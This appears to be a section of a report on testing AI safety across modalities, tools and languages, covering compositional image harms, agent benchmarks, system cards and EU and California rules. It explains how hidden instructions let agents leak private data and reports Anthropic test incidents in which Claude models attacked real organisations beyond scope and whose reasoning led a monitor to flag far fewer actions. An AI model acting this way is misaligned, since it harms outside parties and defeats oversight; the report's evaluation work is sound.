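Composition was not worse for every model. Gemini-2.5's rate was almost the same for composition as for typed descriptions. One judge's ratings put composition 7 points lower, another's put it 5 points higher, and a third's put it about equal. Editing and repeated editing did raise Gemini's rate, but the way Lee and colleagues built the test may have contributed. They generated the input pictures with the same Gemini image model that they later tested and discarded any case in which it refused, so every picture Gemini was asked to edit or combine was one it had already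 generated.

The way the cases were built also leaves some doubt about how many are harmful only in combination. The researchers instructed a model to make each input look harmless alone. Human reviewers then checked that the target was harmful and that the inputs could plausibly lead to it, but their criteria did not include whether each input was harmless alone.

### Safe, or just unable?

Three open models in UniSAFE could combine pictures, and all three looked safer when they did. Their rates of harmful output were 43% to 60% when working from typed descriptions and 26% to 29% when combining pictures. None of the open models refused requests, so refusals can't explain the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often don't understand the more complex instruction and draw something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

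Another result in the same benchmark supports this explanation. Show-o, an older open model, gave harmful answers to 15.5% of typed requests but to none of those written inside a picture. It didn't refuse the requests in pictures either, so it probably couldn't read them. Its successor, Show-o2, gave harmful answers to 13.2% of the requests in pictures.

A direct test would check whether each output contains what the user asked for. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 text-to-image models. They used 51 pairs of harmless concepts, such as a child and an arcade, which together can suggest underage gambling. A picture counted as a failure only if it showed both concepts and their combination was harmful. The researchers also calculated how often a model avoided harm among the pictures that showed both concepts.

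This correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A draws both objects in 40 of 100 pictures, and 36 of those are harmful. Model B draws both in 95 of 100, and 57 of those are harmful. Model A appears safer because only 36% of all its pictures are harmful, compared with 57% for model B. But among the pictures that show both objects, 90% of model A's are harmful, compared with 60% of model B's. An upgrade that only improved model A's ability to draw both objects would therefore make it produce far more harmful pictures.

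Zhang and colleagues found that part of the weaker models' apparent safety came from failing to draw both concepts together. FLUX.1, one of the stronger models, drew both concepts 99.35% of the time and avoided harm in 1.57% of cases. Among pictures that showed both concepts, it avoided harm in 0.93%, so a good part of the 1.57% came from drawing errors.

### When the output also looks harmless

Checking the output by itself has the same weakness as checking each input by itself. An instruction to open a panel and disconnect the red wire looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the panel belongs to high-voltage equipment. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* to explain why their benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, judges every output twice, once by itself and once with a summary of what the user was trying to do.

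Uni-SafeBench has 2,939 malicious requests across seven kinds of task. In four of them, the model answers a question about a picture, and the harm is in the picture, in the text, in both, or only in the combination. GPT-4o's answers were safe in 93% of the cases where only the combination was harmful. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* found the same model safe on only 51% of its hand-written cases. The two results are hard to reconcile, especially since Peng and colleagues drew on that benchmark to build Uni-SafeBench.

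The difference may come from the standard used to judge answers. Errors by the automated judge probably don't explain it, because human annotators agreed with 97% of its decisions on these cases. In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, the judge received a written warning that named the hazard a good answer should notice. Uni-SafeBench counts any harmless response as safe, even one that never mentions the hazard, so an answer that only gives camera settings to the user at the cliff edge could pass.

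Of the seven tasks, safety was weakest in malicious image editing. Bagel, an open model, produced an unsafe result for half of these requests and never refused one. Edited pictures are also harder to judge without knowing the request. The automated judge agreed with people on 93% of edits when given the user's intent and on 80% when given only the picture.

Peng and colleagues also found weaker safety on typed requests alone, with no other input to combine. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, responded safely to 98% of malicious typed requests. Bagel and Tar-7B, which developers built from it by adding the ability to understand and generate pictures, responded safely to 51% and 66%. The comparison can't show which part of the retraining caused the drop, but a developer who adds pictures to a model needs to repeat the old text tests too.

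### Screening the words but not the picture

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, examined how image editing systems weigh the picture and the written instruction. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions, making 5,940 requests. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three reduced the risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked for something harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that a Gemini system and an OpenAI system blocked.

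| Instruction | Gemini, safe picture | Gemini, unsafe picture | OpenAI, safe picture | OpenAI, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6 | 24.2 | 6.8 | 22.4 |
| Risk-reducing | 11.2 | 20.2 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| Harmful | 86.9 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 81.7 |

The Gemini and OpenAI systems both blocked most harmful instructions but let through more than three-quarters of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. The picture and the instruction also interacted. An unsafe picture multiplied the odds of a block by 2.7 for Gemini and 4.0 for OpenAI when the instruction was neutral, but made almost no difference when the instruction was harmful.

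Unlike the cliff photograph, the unsafe pictures in these cases are harmful by themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent picture, and they recorded only whether the system allowed the edit, not whether the result was harmful. Still, a system that often overlooks plainly violent pictures is unlikely to notice when a harmless picture contributes to a danger.

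Both systems made the opposite error when they blocked about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture safer. A combination can be less harmful than one of its parts, so a filter that checks only the picture will refuse people who are trying to remove the harm.

Picture screening was weak except for sexual content. Across all nine instructions, the OpenAI system allowed 60% of edits to safe pictures in this category and 15% of edits to unsafe ones. Developers have worked on detectors for sexual images for many years, so this suggests that systems can screen pictures well when such detectors exist.

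### What the tests have to contain

To test whether refusals carry over from typed to spoken requests, testers can take a set of typed requests that the model refuses, present them in other formats, and use a covering array to choose which mixtures of formats to try. They have no such starting point when the harm exists only in a combination of inputs. "Where should I stand?" is harmless in every language and channel, and none of the factors in the chat model's nine-test array describes what a picture shows, so the array would never reveal the cliff problem.

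Testers could add one factor for the scene and another for the kind of advice. An array would then include the cliff with the request for a pose, but only if somebody had listed both. Finding such cases takes work. For the AI-assisted part of the test set in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, the researchers sampled 2,000 photographs, had a model write 1,019 questions, and kept 102 after automated and human checks. In one check, they gave a model each question without its picture and discarded the question if either the question or the answer was unsafe.

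A test also needs harmless variants of each dangerous pair of picture and question. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) trains models on two questions about the same picture, one that becomes harmful with the picture and one that stays benign. A test needs both kinds of question, or a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about a photograph of a cliff. It should also pair the first kind of question with a safe picture, to catch a model that refuses every request for advice on posing.

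Developers have to keep some pairs out of training so they can test whether a repair works on new ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on particular combinations of concepts and found that it did worse on combinations it hadn't seen. Testing a model only on the pairs used to repair it may just measure how well it memorized them.

When a model fails on one of these pairs, testers can put what the picture shows into words: "I'm standing at the edge of a cliff. Where should I stand for the most dramatic shot?" If the model now gives a warning, it can recognise the danger in text but didn't infer it from the picture and question together. If it still suggests moving closer, the problem isn't limited to pictures, and better image training alone is unlikely to fix it.

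## What goes wrong when a model is given several tools?

If a model without tools misses the danger at the edge of a cliff, it gives bad advice that the user can still ignore, but a model with tools can act on its mistake before anyone sees it. Each tool's result also goes back into the model as new input, so one mistake can lead to the next. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, as a constant loop of taking in information, planning and acting.

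The order of the calls matters too. With k tools, a model can make kᵐ sequences of m calls, because each call can use any of the tools. Ten tools can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, but they allow 10,000 sequences of four calls and 10 billion sequences of ten. These figures don't include variations in what the model puts into each call, such as the text and address of an email. Sequence covering arrays use each event only once per test, so they can't cover sequences that repeat a call.

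Software engineers usually test the parts of a system first and then how they work together. Kohl and colleagues do this for agents by replacing the language model with preset replies, which makes every run repeatable. Such a test can show that the email tool sends a message to the address it receives, but not whether the real model would choose the right address after reading a confusing search result.

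Some failures appear only at a certain point in a conversation. For example, an airline's booking agent should check that a booking can be cancelled, ask the customer to confirm, and only then cancel it. To find out whether the agent ever skips the confirmation, a tester first has to bring the conversation to the point where the agent should ask for it.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this without seeing the agent's code. The program holds trial conversations with the agent and maps the steps it observes. It then replays a conversation up to each step and tries something the agent should refuse. On average, its tests covered 39 to 46 checkpoints in each of four agents. They covered two to seven fewer when the researchers replaced the specific targets with a summary of the map,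 so aiming at particular steps brought a modest gain.

### Three capabilities that leak data together

An outsider can steal private data from an agent that has three capabilities, each useful and harmless by itself. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

The theft works because the model receives everything as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email. If the hidden text contains a request for private data, the model may fetch the data and send it.

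Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without outside content the attacker can't reach the model, and without a way to send data out the model can't pass it to the attacker. This is an interaction among three features, as Apel and colleagues define the term.

Testing every pair of capabilities can miss a failure that occurs only when three are on together. If each of the three is either on or off, four tests can cover every pair of settings: one with all three off, and three that each have a different two on. None of these tests has all three on. Another set of four also covers every pair, with all three on in one test and a single capability on in each of the others. A set of tests chosen only to cover every pair therefore includes the dangerous combination only by chance.

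To expose the leak, testers must turn on all three capabilities and plant an instruction in the outside content, because the user in these cases asks for something harmless, such as a summary. The model must then make its calls in an order that allows the leak. If it has one tool for each capability, it can make 27 sequences of three calls, but it uses all three tools and sends the message last in only two of them.

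Testers need to count capabilities rather than tools. Willison describes a flaw in the official connector between models and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This one tool could read strangers' public comments, open private code, and publish proposed changes that could expose the private material. In an array with one on-off factor per tool, this would count as a failure with a single condition.

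Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases that Willison lists, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Those fixes don't protect people who combine tools from different suppliers. The attacks have continued. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

The three-capability condition covers theft but not accidents. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. Screening outside content for hidden instructions would not have prevented this, because the trigger was a missing file.

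### What existing agent tests leave out

Many agent failures involve neither an attacker nor a malicious user. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to forward a confidential financial report to the head of billing. The agent searches the contacts and finds two matches, an employee and an outside contractor. It picks the first result, which is the contractor, and sends the report there. Both tools work as designed, but the agent treats an ambiguous search result as a definite answer.

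Chen and colleagues built SafeAudit to find failures like this that existing safety benchmarks miss. It first gives a language model a description of the tools in one environment, such as a simulated email account or travel service. The model then writes 25 failure patterns, each based on a chain of about three to five tool calls in which one call returns something ambiguous, outdated or deceptive and a later call relies on it.

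The language model then turns each pattern into 20 concrete tests, or 500 per environment. It varies the user (for example, a start-up's finance chief or a charity's treasurer) and how much the user leaves to the agent's judgement.

The 25 patterns chosen by a language model are a sample, although Chen and colleagues call this systematic enumeration. Some of their environments have 40 tools, which allow 64,000 sequences of three calls. Unlike a covering array, the 25 patterns don't guarantee that any particular combination appears.

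SafeAudit's next task is to estimate how much of this the benchmark already covers. It does so in three steps.

1. A language model turns each of the benchmark's own cases into a safety rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". For example, a rule might require the agent to ask the user whenever a search finds more than one recipient.
2. SafeAudit picks the rule that makes the most benchmark cases safe, then the rule that fixes the most of the remaining cases, and continues until none is unsafe. People remove rules that repeat each other, which leaves 7 to 20 per environment.
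3. SafeAudit runs the new tests with the first rule in the agent's instructions. A judge model rates the agent's actions, and any test rated safe drops out. The remaining tests go on to the next rule.

The uncovered rate is the share of all new tests that are still unsafe after the last rule. For example, if 120 of 500 tests are still unsafe, the rate is 24%.

Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful uses of tools, and ToolSafety covers misuse of outside services. The table gives the range of uncovered rates across each benchmark's environments.

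| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 52–70% | 52–63% | 11–28% |
| AgentHarm | 13–19% | 6–10% | 12–20% |
| ToolSafety | 42–78% | 6–30% | 10–35% |

The paper's main claim is that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The uncovered share was above 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, but in none of the AgentHarm combinations.

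Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models in five Agent-SafetyBench environments. GPT-5 had the lowest rates, from 6.6% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B had the highest, from 27.8% to 46.4%.

Starting from chains of calls usually found more failures than asking a language model to list them. In the health environment, GPT-4o-mini's uncovered rate was 69.6% with SafeAudit's tests and 20.2% with the simpler method. Part of SafeAudit's lead may come from selecting hard tests, because its generator was told to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that simple rules would block. The prompt for the simpler method had no such instruction. Even so, a method that starts from categories of risk beat SafeAudit in five of the 36 combinations.

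The uncovered rate also depends heavily on the agent, although it is supposed to measure the benchmark. A test that the agent would have passed without any rules counts as covered, so GPT-5's low rates partly reflect its safety training.

A weak agent can also have a low rate because it fails to carry out the task. In the health environment, Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 18.2%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini. But Llama also completed fewer harmless tasks in the Agent-SafetyBench environments, at 56% to 72%, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

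The main judge was right 91.5% of the time, so its error rate was about as large as GPT-5's uncovered rates. A test stays in the count only if the judge rates it unsafe under every rule, which should remove most random errors but not consistent ones. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge instead, GPT-4o-mini's rate in the email environment fell from 56.4% to 45.8%, though SafeAudit still found more than the simpler method.

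To see whether more tests would uncover more unsafe behaviour, the researchers calculated the rate for the first 10 tests from a large pool, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. In the two environments they tried, the rate rose and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the tests were gradually covering more of the unsafe behaviour. But a percentage normally levels off as the sample grows, even if new kinds of failure keep appearing. Counting distinct kinds of failure would give a better idea of how many remain.

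### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' computers while Anthropic was testing them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six with such break-ins, across three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

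Although offensive tasks are normal in such an exercise and live connections are normal in everyday use, the combination became dangerous because the models believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 and an internal research model concluded that the internet they were connected to was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 treated the machines it found as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated.

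In a more detailed assessment in September, Anthropic tested which conditions mattered. It took the records of the runs, changed one thing at a time, and let the model continue from that point.

| Model | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the connection was live | It dropped its original way of uploading the package, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
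| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | The rate fell to 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | The rate fell to zero |
| Internal model | Permission to quit if the exercise broke down | It always quit within four turns of losing its target |

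The effect of a warning depended heavily on where it appeared. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A test that gave the reminder only immediately before the action would have made the model look much safer than it was.

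The models were also running without the filters that block hacking in released products, and their instructions didn't list which systems were off limits. In three of the four incidents, the model had failed to reach or break into its intended target. These three conditions, together with the offensive task, the live connection and the false statement about internet access, make six, the most that any failure in the NIST studies required.

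Not all six were necessary. In a separate exercise, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

OpenAI models had the same problem as Claude. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models with accidental internet access broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in their exercise.

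The failure appeared in only six of 141,006 runs, probably because the conditions that commonly produce it rarely occurred together. When Anthropic recreated the main conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may be too high, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that decided its surroundings were fake was correct. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

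In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. By September it also blamed the models' reasoning, partly because of an experiment with the tool results from Mythos 5's run. The company showed each result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Testing the model on each result separately would have missed the problem.

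The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it had only the messages, tool calls and results, but about 1% when it could also read the reasoning. In this case, the extra input made the monitor much less effective.

### A tool call that made models safer

Using a tool can also make a model harder to misuse. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, tested seven models on 202 harmful image-and-text requests from MM-SafetyBench. In one condition, the model received the request immediately. In another, it first solved a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool, which returned a picture.

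The earlier tool call lowered the attack success rate in all seven models, from an average of 42% to 28%. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the rate fell from 36.1% to 23.8%. With 202 requests in each condition, the standard error of that difference is at most about 4.5 percentage points, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

An earlier turn containing only text barely changed the average attack success rate, which was 42% or 43% depending on the text. The content of the returned picture also had little effect. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate stayed at about 26% when noise or an unsafe-looking image replaced the picture.

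It is less clear whether an earlier picture would help without a tool call. Tian and colleagues report rates for Qwen3-VL-235B of 38.1% after a neutral picture and 35.6% after a harmful one, which suggests that a picture alone wouldn't help. But they report exactly the same two rates for the text-only turns, so the results may not come from separate experiments. If the experiments were separate, the benefit requires both the tool call and the returned picture, and would be an interaction that improves safety.

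Tian and colleagues suggest that the tool call moves the model's internal state in a direction associated with safe answers. Their experiment put the call before the harmful request, so it doesn't show that giving a model an image tool makes it safer. Testers should start a new conversation for each harmful request, or vary what comes before it, because a harmless image task early in the conversation could hide failures that would occur if a user made the harmful request first.

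## What do developers and regulators check when a model gains a new input?

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on how they tested it and what safeguards they added. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that could listen and speak as well as read and write. OpenAI used a program called Voice Engine to convert the typed requests from its existing safety tests into speech, then played them to GPT-4o. It then ran its usual text classifier, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, on transcripts of the spoken replies.

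| Result | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Replies that were not needless refusals | 81% | 82% |

OpenAI concluded that refusals had carried over well from text to speech. The figures broadly support this, but unsafe replies rose from about 5% in text to 7% in speech, an increase of two-fifths. The table doesn't include sample sizes. If the two sets of replies were independent, a two-point gap would need about 1,100 requests each in text and speech to be statistically significant.

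### What the converted tests could miss

OpenAI acknowledged limits to this method. Text-to-speech programs handle equations and code badly, so it left such requests out or rewrote them. Synthetic audio may also differ from real conversations in intonation, background noise and how often people talk over each other. To check part of this, OpenAI repeated some tests with 27 English voice samples from speakers in a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour. But it saw anecdotal evidence that echoes, background noise, poor recordings and interruptions made the model less safe. RedVox later measured a similar weakness in several other models.

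A transcript also leaves out anything that exists only in the sound. In rare cases, GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, which a text classifier would never detect. OpenAI built a separate classifier to compare the model's voice with the approved voices and end the conversation if it didn't match. It also wrote new tests for hazards that don't arise with typed requests, such as asking the model to identify a stranger from a recording. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused 83% of these requests, and the released version refused 98%.

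For mixtures of inputs, OpenAI relied partly on more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They worked in four phases:

1. Ten people tested an early version with audio and text, one turn at a time.
2. Thirty people tested a version that also accepted images, with longer conversations.
3. Sixty-five people tested a version that could also produce images.
4. Sixty-five people used the iPhone app, with live audio and video.

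The last phase matters because a voice product can behave differently from the same company's programming interface, as it did in the tests of advice to an injured person. Red teamers can also find interactions that nobody thought to list. However, free exploration doesn't show which combinations they tried or how often each one fails unless someone turns their findings into a measured test, as OpenAI did with some of them.

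When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, it used only text to test hacking, biological threats and the ability to act autonomously, but used both text and voice to test persuasion. Text just reached the company's "medium" risk level for persuasion, while voice, the new modality, stayed at "low". When discussing users' emotional attachment to the model, OpenAI noted that tools and longer memory add complexity. It said it intended to study how combining audio with the model's other features might affect behaviour.

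### What more recent system cards report

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests that combine text and images. Its score for hateful content was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the extra filters that protect the released product, so those results describe the model alone.

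OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks per query, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but at that rate, at least one of 100 independent attacks would still succeed about 19% of the time. The average also doesn't show whether some tools are more vulnerable than others.

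In the same card, OpenAI retired two older injection tests, one for connectors to outside services and one for search and function calls, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. An easy test is a poor measure of progress, but it can still be useful when a developer adds a feature, since a sudden failure would show that the change had broken something. OpenAI does keep known jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, and tests new models against them.

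Google's model cards give separate safety results for text, requests in several languages, and images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash of −3.1% for text, +0.1% for several languages and −2.3% for images. Google calls the increase "non-egregious", which suggests that a plus sign means more violations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro of +0.10% for text, +0.11% for several languages and −0.33% for images.

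Changes like these don't show which modality is weaker. Suppose the old model gave unsafe answers to 5% of typed requests and 20% of image requests (both rates are invented). Falls of 3.1 and 2.3 percentage points would bring those rates to 1.9% and 17.7%. The card would show two similar improvements, but image requests would still get unsafe answers about nine times as often as typed ones. Separate results for each input type also reveal little about how a model handles combined inputs. In Omni-SafetyBench, Gemini 3 Flash did well with single inputs but much worse with some combinations.

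Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes capability tests on images and other modalities, computer use, search and several languages. These tests measure how well the model does a task, but a model can read images very well and still comply with too many harmful requests that contain them.

The table compares these descriptions. Companies choose what to publish, so a gap in the last column doesn't mean the developer skipped the test.

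| Model | Tested separately | Tested together | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text, speech, and English in different accents | Audio with images or video, by red teamers | How often each mixture caused harm |
| GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to hidden instructions | Text with images; chats with connected plugins | Which plugins were on together, and in which languages |
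| Claude Opus 5 | Skill with several modalities, search and several languages | Computer use, which involves reading a screen and acting on it | How safety varies across these areas |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | Safety with text, images and several languages | Not stated | Safety with audio, video and tools; whether the language tests included images |

Relaxing a filter can also open a safety gap, even when a model gains no new input. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards target the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A developer who makes a change like this needs to repeat the tests that depended on the old filter.

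A product can also change while the model stays the same. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the Astra card. Dots are always-on agents that run on the existing model.

### When Europe's code calls for a new assessment

Europe's code of practice and California's SB 53 both specify when a developer must reassess or report on a model. Neither calls for testing every pair of modalities, tools and languages, and both leave the choice of combinations largely to the developer.

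The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced ones. The chairs who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

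A developer that follows the code completes a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. The developer must update both if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code's examples include "access to additional tools" and material changes to the model's "integrations into AI systems".

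New modalities are not among those examples, but the code elsewhere lists the ability to process several modalities as a capability. A material change in capabilities is one of the triggers. A developer that added speech to a text model could still argue that this change in capabilities was not material to the risks in question.

When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something else triggers the assessment, such as an incident involving a similar model, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. The risk is that old results no longer hold, as when software engineers retest only part of a product after adding a feature. In Uni-SafeBench, models extended to handle pictures were less safe on typed requests than the text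 model they came from.

The code also requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The closest it comes to a rule about combinations is a requirement that developers "match the expected use context", for example by giving the model equivalent tool access during tests. A company that plans to sell an agent that reads private files, browses the web and sends email should therefore test the agent with all three capabilities on.

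That still falls well short of covering every pair. A developer with ten optional tools has to decide which combinations represent expected use. Turning everything on, the obvious choice, misses failures that occur only when a feature is off, as the Linux bugs showed.

The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different risk scenario, or know of any difference between the models, including in tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. A new input that weakens refusals could leave the benchmark scores unchanged, so protection would depend mainly on the other two conditions. Those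 work only if the developer has thought of the problem, and developers often don't anticipate feature interactions.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would probably fall outside this chapter. Every developer must consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but bad advice to one person on a cliff edge is unlikely to count as one unless the same failure could cause harm on a much larger scale.

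### What California requires for a modified model

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the required contents, which include the model's release date, intended uses, supported languages, and output modalities. If a developer adds speech input to a model that still replies in text, the entry for output modalities stays the same.

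ZwillGen, another law firm, explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. Their reports must also include assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Goodwin writes that a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Mayer Brown (2025) writes that it must cover, among other things, how the company uses outside evaluators and how it assesses risks when deciding whether to deploy a model.

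The trigger doesn't specify whether a new input or tool makes a model "substantially modified". Retraining a model to understand speech seems more likely to qualify than connecting an unchanged model to an email account, although the email account may be more dangerous. A developer must also publish any "material modification" of its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't define the term.

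California lawmakers chose this light approach deliberately. State Assembly staff wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans. The final text of *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

### Triggers that companies set for themselves

Companies also have their own rules for when to test a model again. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. The policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold.

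These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a new input may not trigger them if it makes the model easier to misuse but leaves its skills unchanged. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A less skilled model would not reach that level by gaining an email tool, even if the tool gave it the last of the three capabilities that together let an outsider steal private data.

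## How can evaluation keep up as modalities, tools and formats multiply?

Laws and company policies leave developers to decide which combinations of features to test. A developer who makes a new decision for every release will probably test the newest feature and forget to test how it interacts with the older ones. A written test plan makes this less likely and lets the developer calculate in advance how much testing each new input or tool will need.

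### A test plan, step by step

The nine-test example used a chat model with three values each for language, channel, tool and history. Testers should first check whether those are the right factors. They can start with everything a user or an attacker can change, then add conditions from known failures. In the tests of advice to an injured person, voice products did worse than the same companies' programming interfaces, so the product should be a factor. For data theft, testers should list capabilities, such as reading text written by strangers, rather than tools, because one tool can have several capabilities.

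Next, testers should rule out only the combinations that the system can't carry out. If a voice app hides the email button but the model can still call the email tool, the test plan should still include spoken requests that use email.

The third step is to match the strength of the array to the severity of the harm. Suppose the testers have 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of which concern severe harm. For each request, covering every pair takes nine tests and covering every triple takes 27. If they run 27 tests on each severe request and nine on each of the others, they have 100 × 27 + 900 × 9 = 10,800 responses to judge. Covering triples for every request would produce 27,000, and testing every configuration would produce 81,000.

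Testers then take a set of seed requests, which are plain typed requests that the model normally refuses, and convert them into the form each configuration calls for. To test spoken Swahili after a long document, for example, they translate each seed, record it and put the document before it. Because every configuration uses the same seeds, a higher failure rate can't come from a harder set of requests. The conversion can still go wrong, so testers should check the translations and recordings and ask the model a harmless question about each input to see whether it understood. They also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything in Swahili would look safe.

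The last step is to search further where failures appear. As with the failed test in spoken Swahili, testers look for combinations that appear in failing tests but in no passing ones. This rule assumes that the software behaves the same way every time a test is run. For less predictable systems, *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) treats a combination as suspect if it appears more than a chosen number of times as often in failures as in passes. The method also filters out any triple that contains an already suspect pair, so that one cause doesn't produce a long list of suspects.

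Once testers have traced the failure to spoken Swahili through further runs, they can try more speakers, noisier recordings and the email tool to see how far the problem extends. They should add any failures they confirm to a permanent list of tests for later releases, even if the regular array would also cover that pair.

### What a new input or tool costs

Suppose the developer adds video as a fourth channel. Video can appear with three languages, three tools and three kinds of history, so there are nine new pairs. The minimum number of tests rises from nine to 12, because each of the four channels has to appear with each of the three languages.

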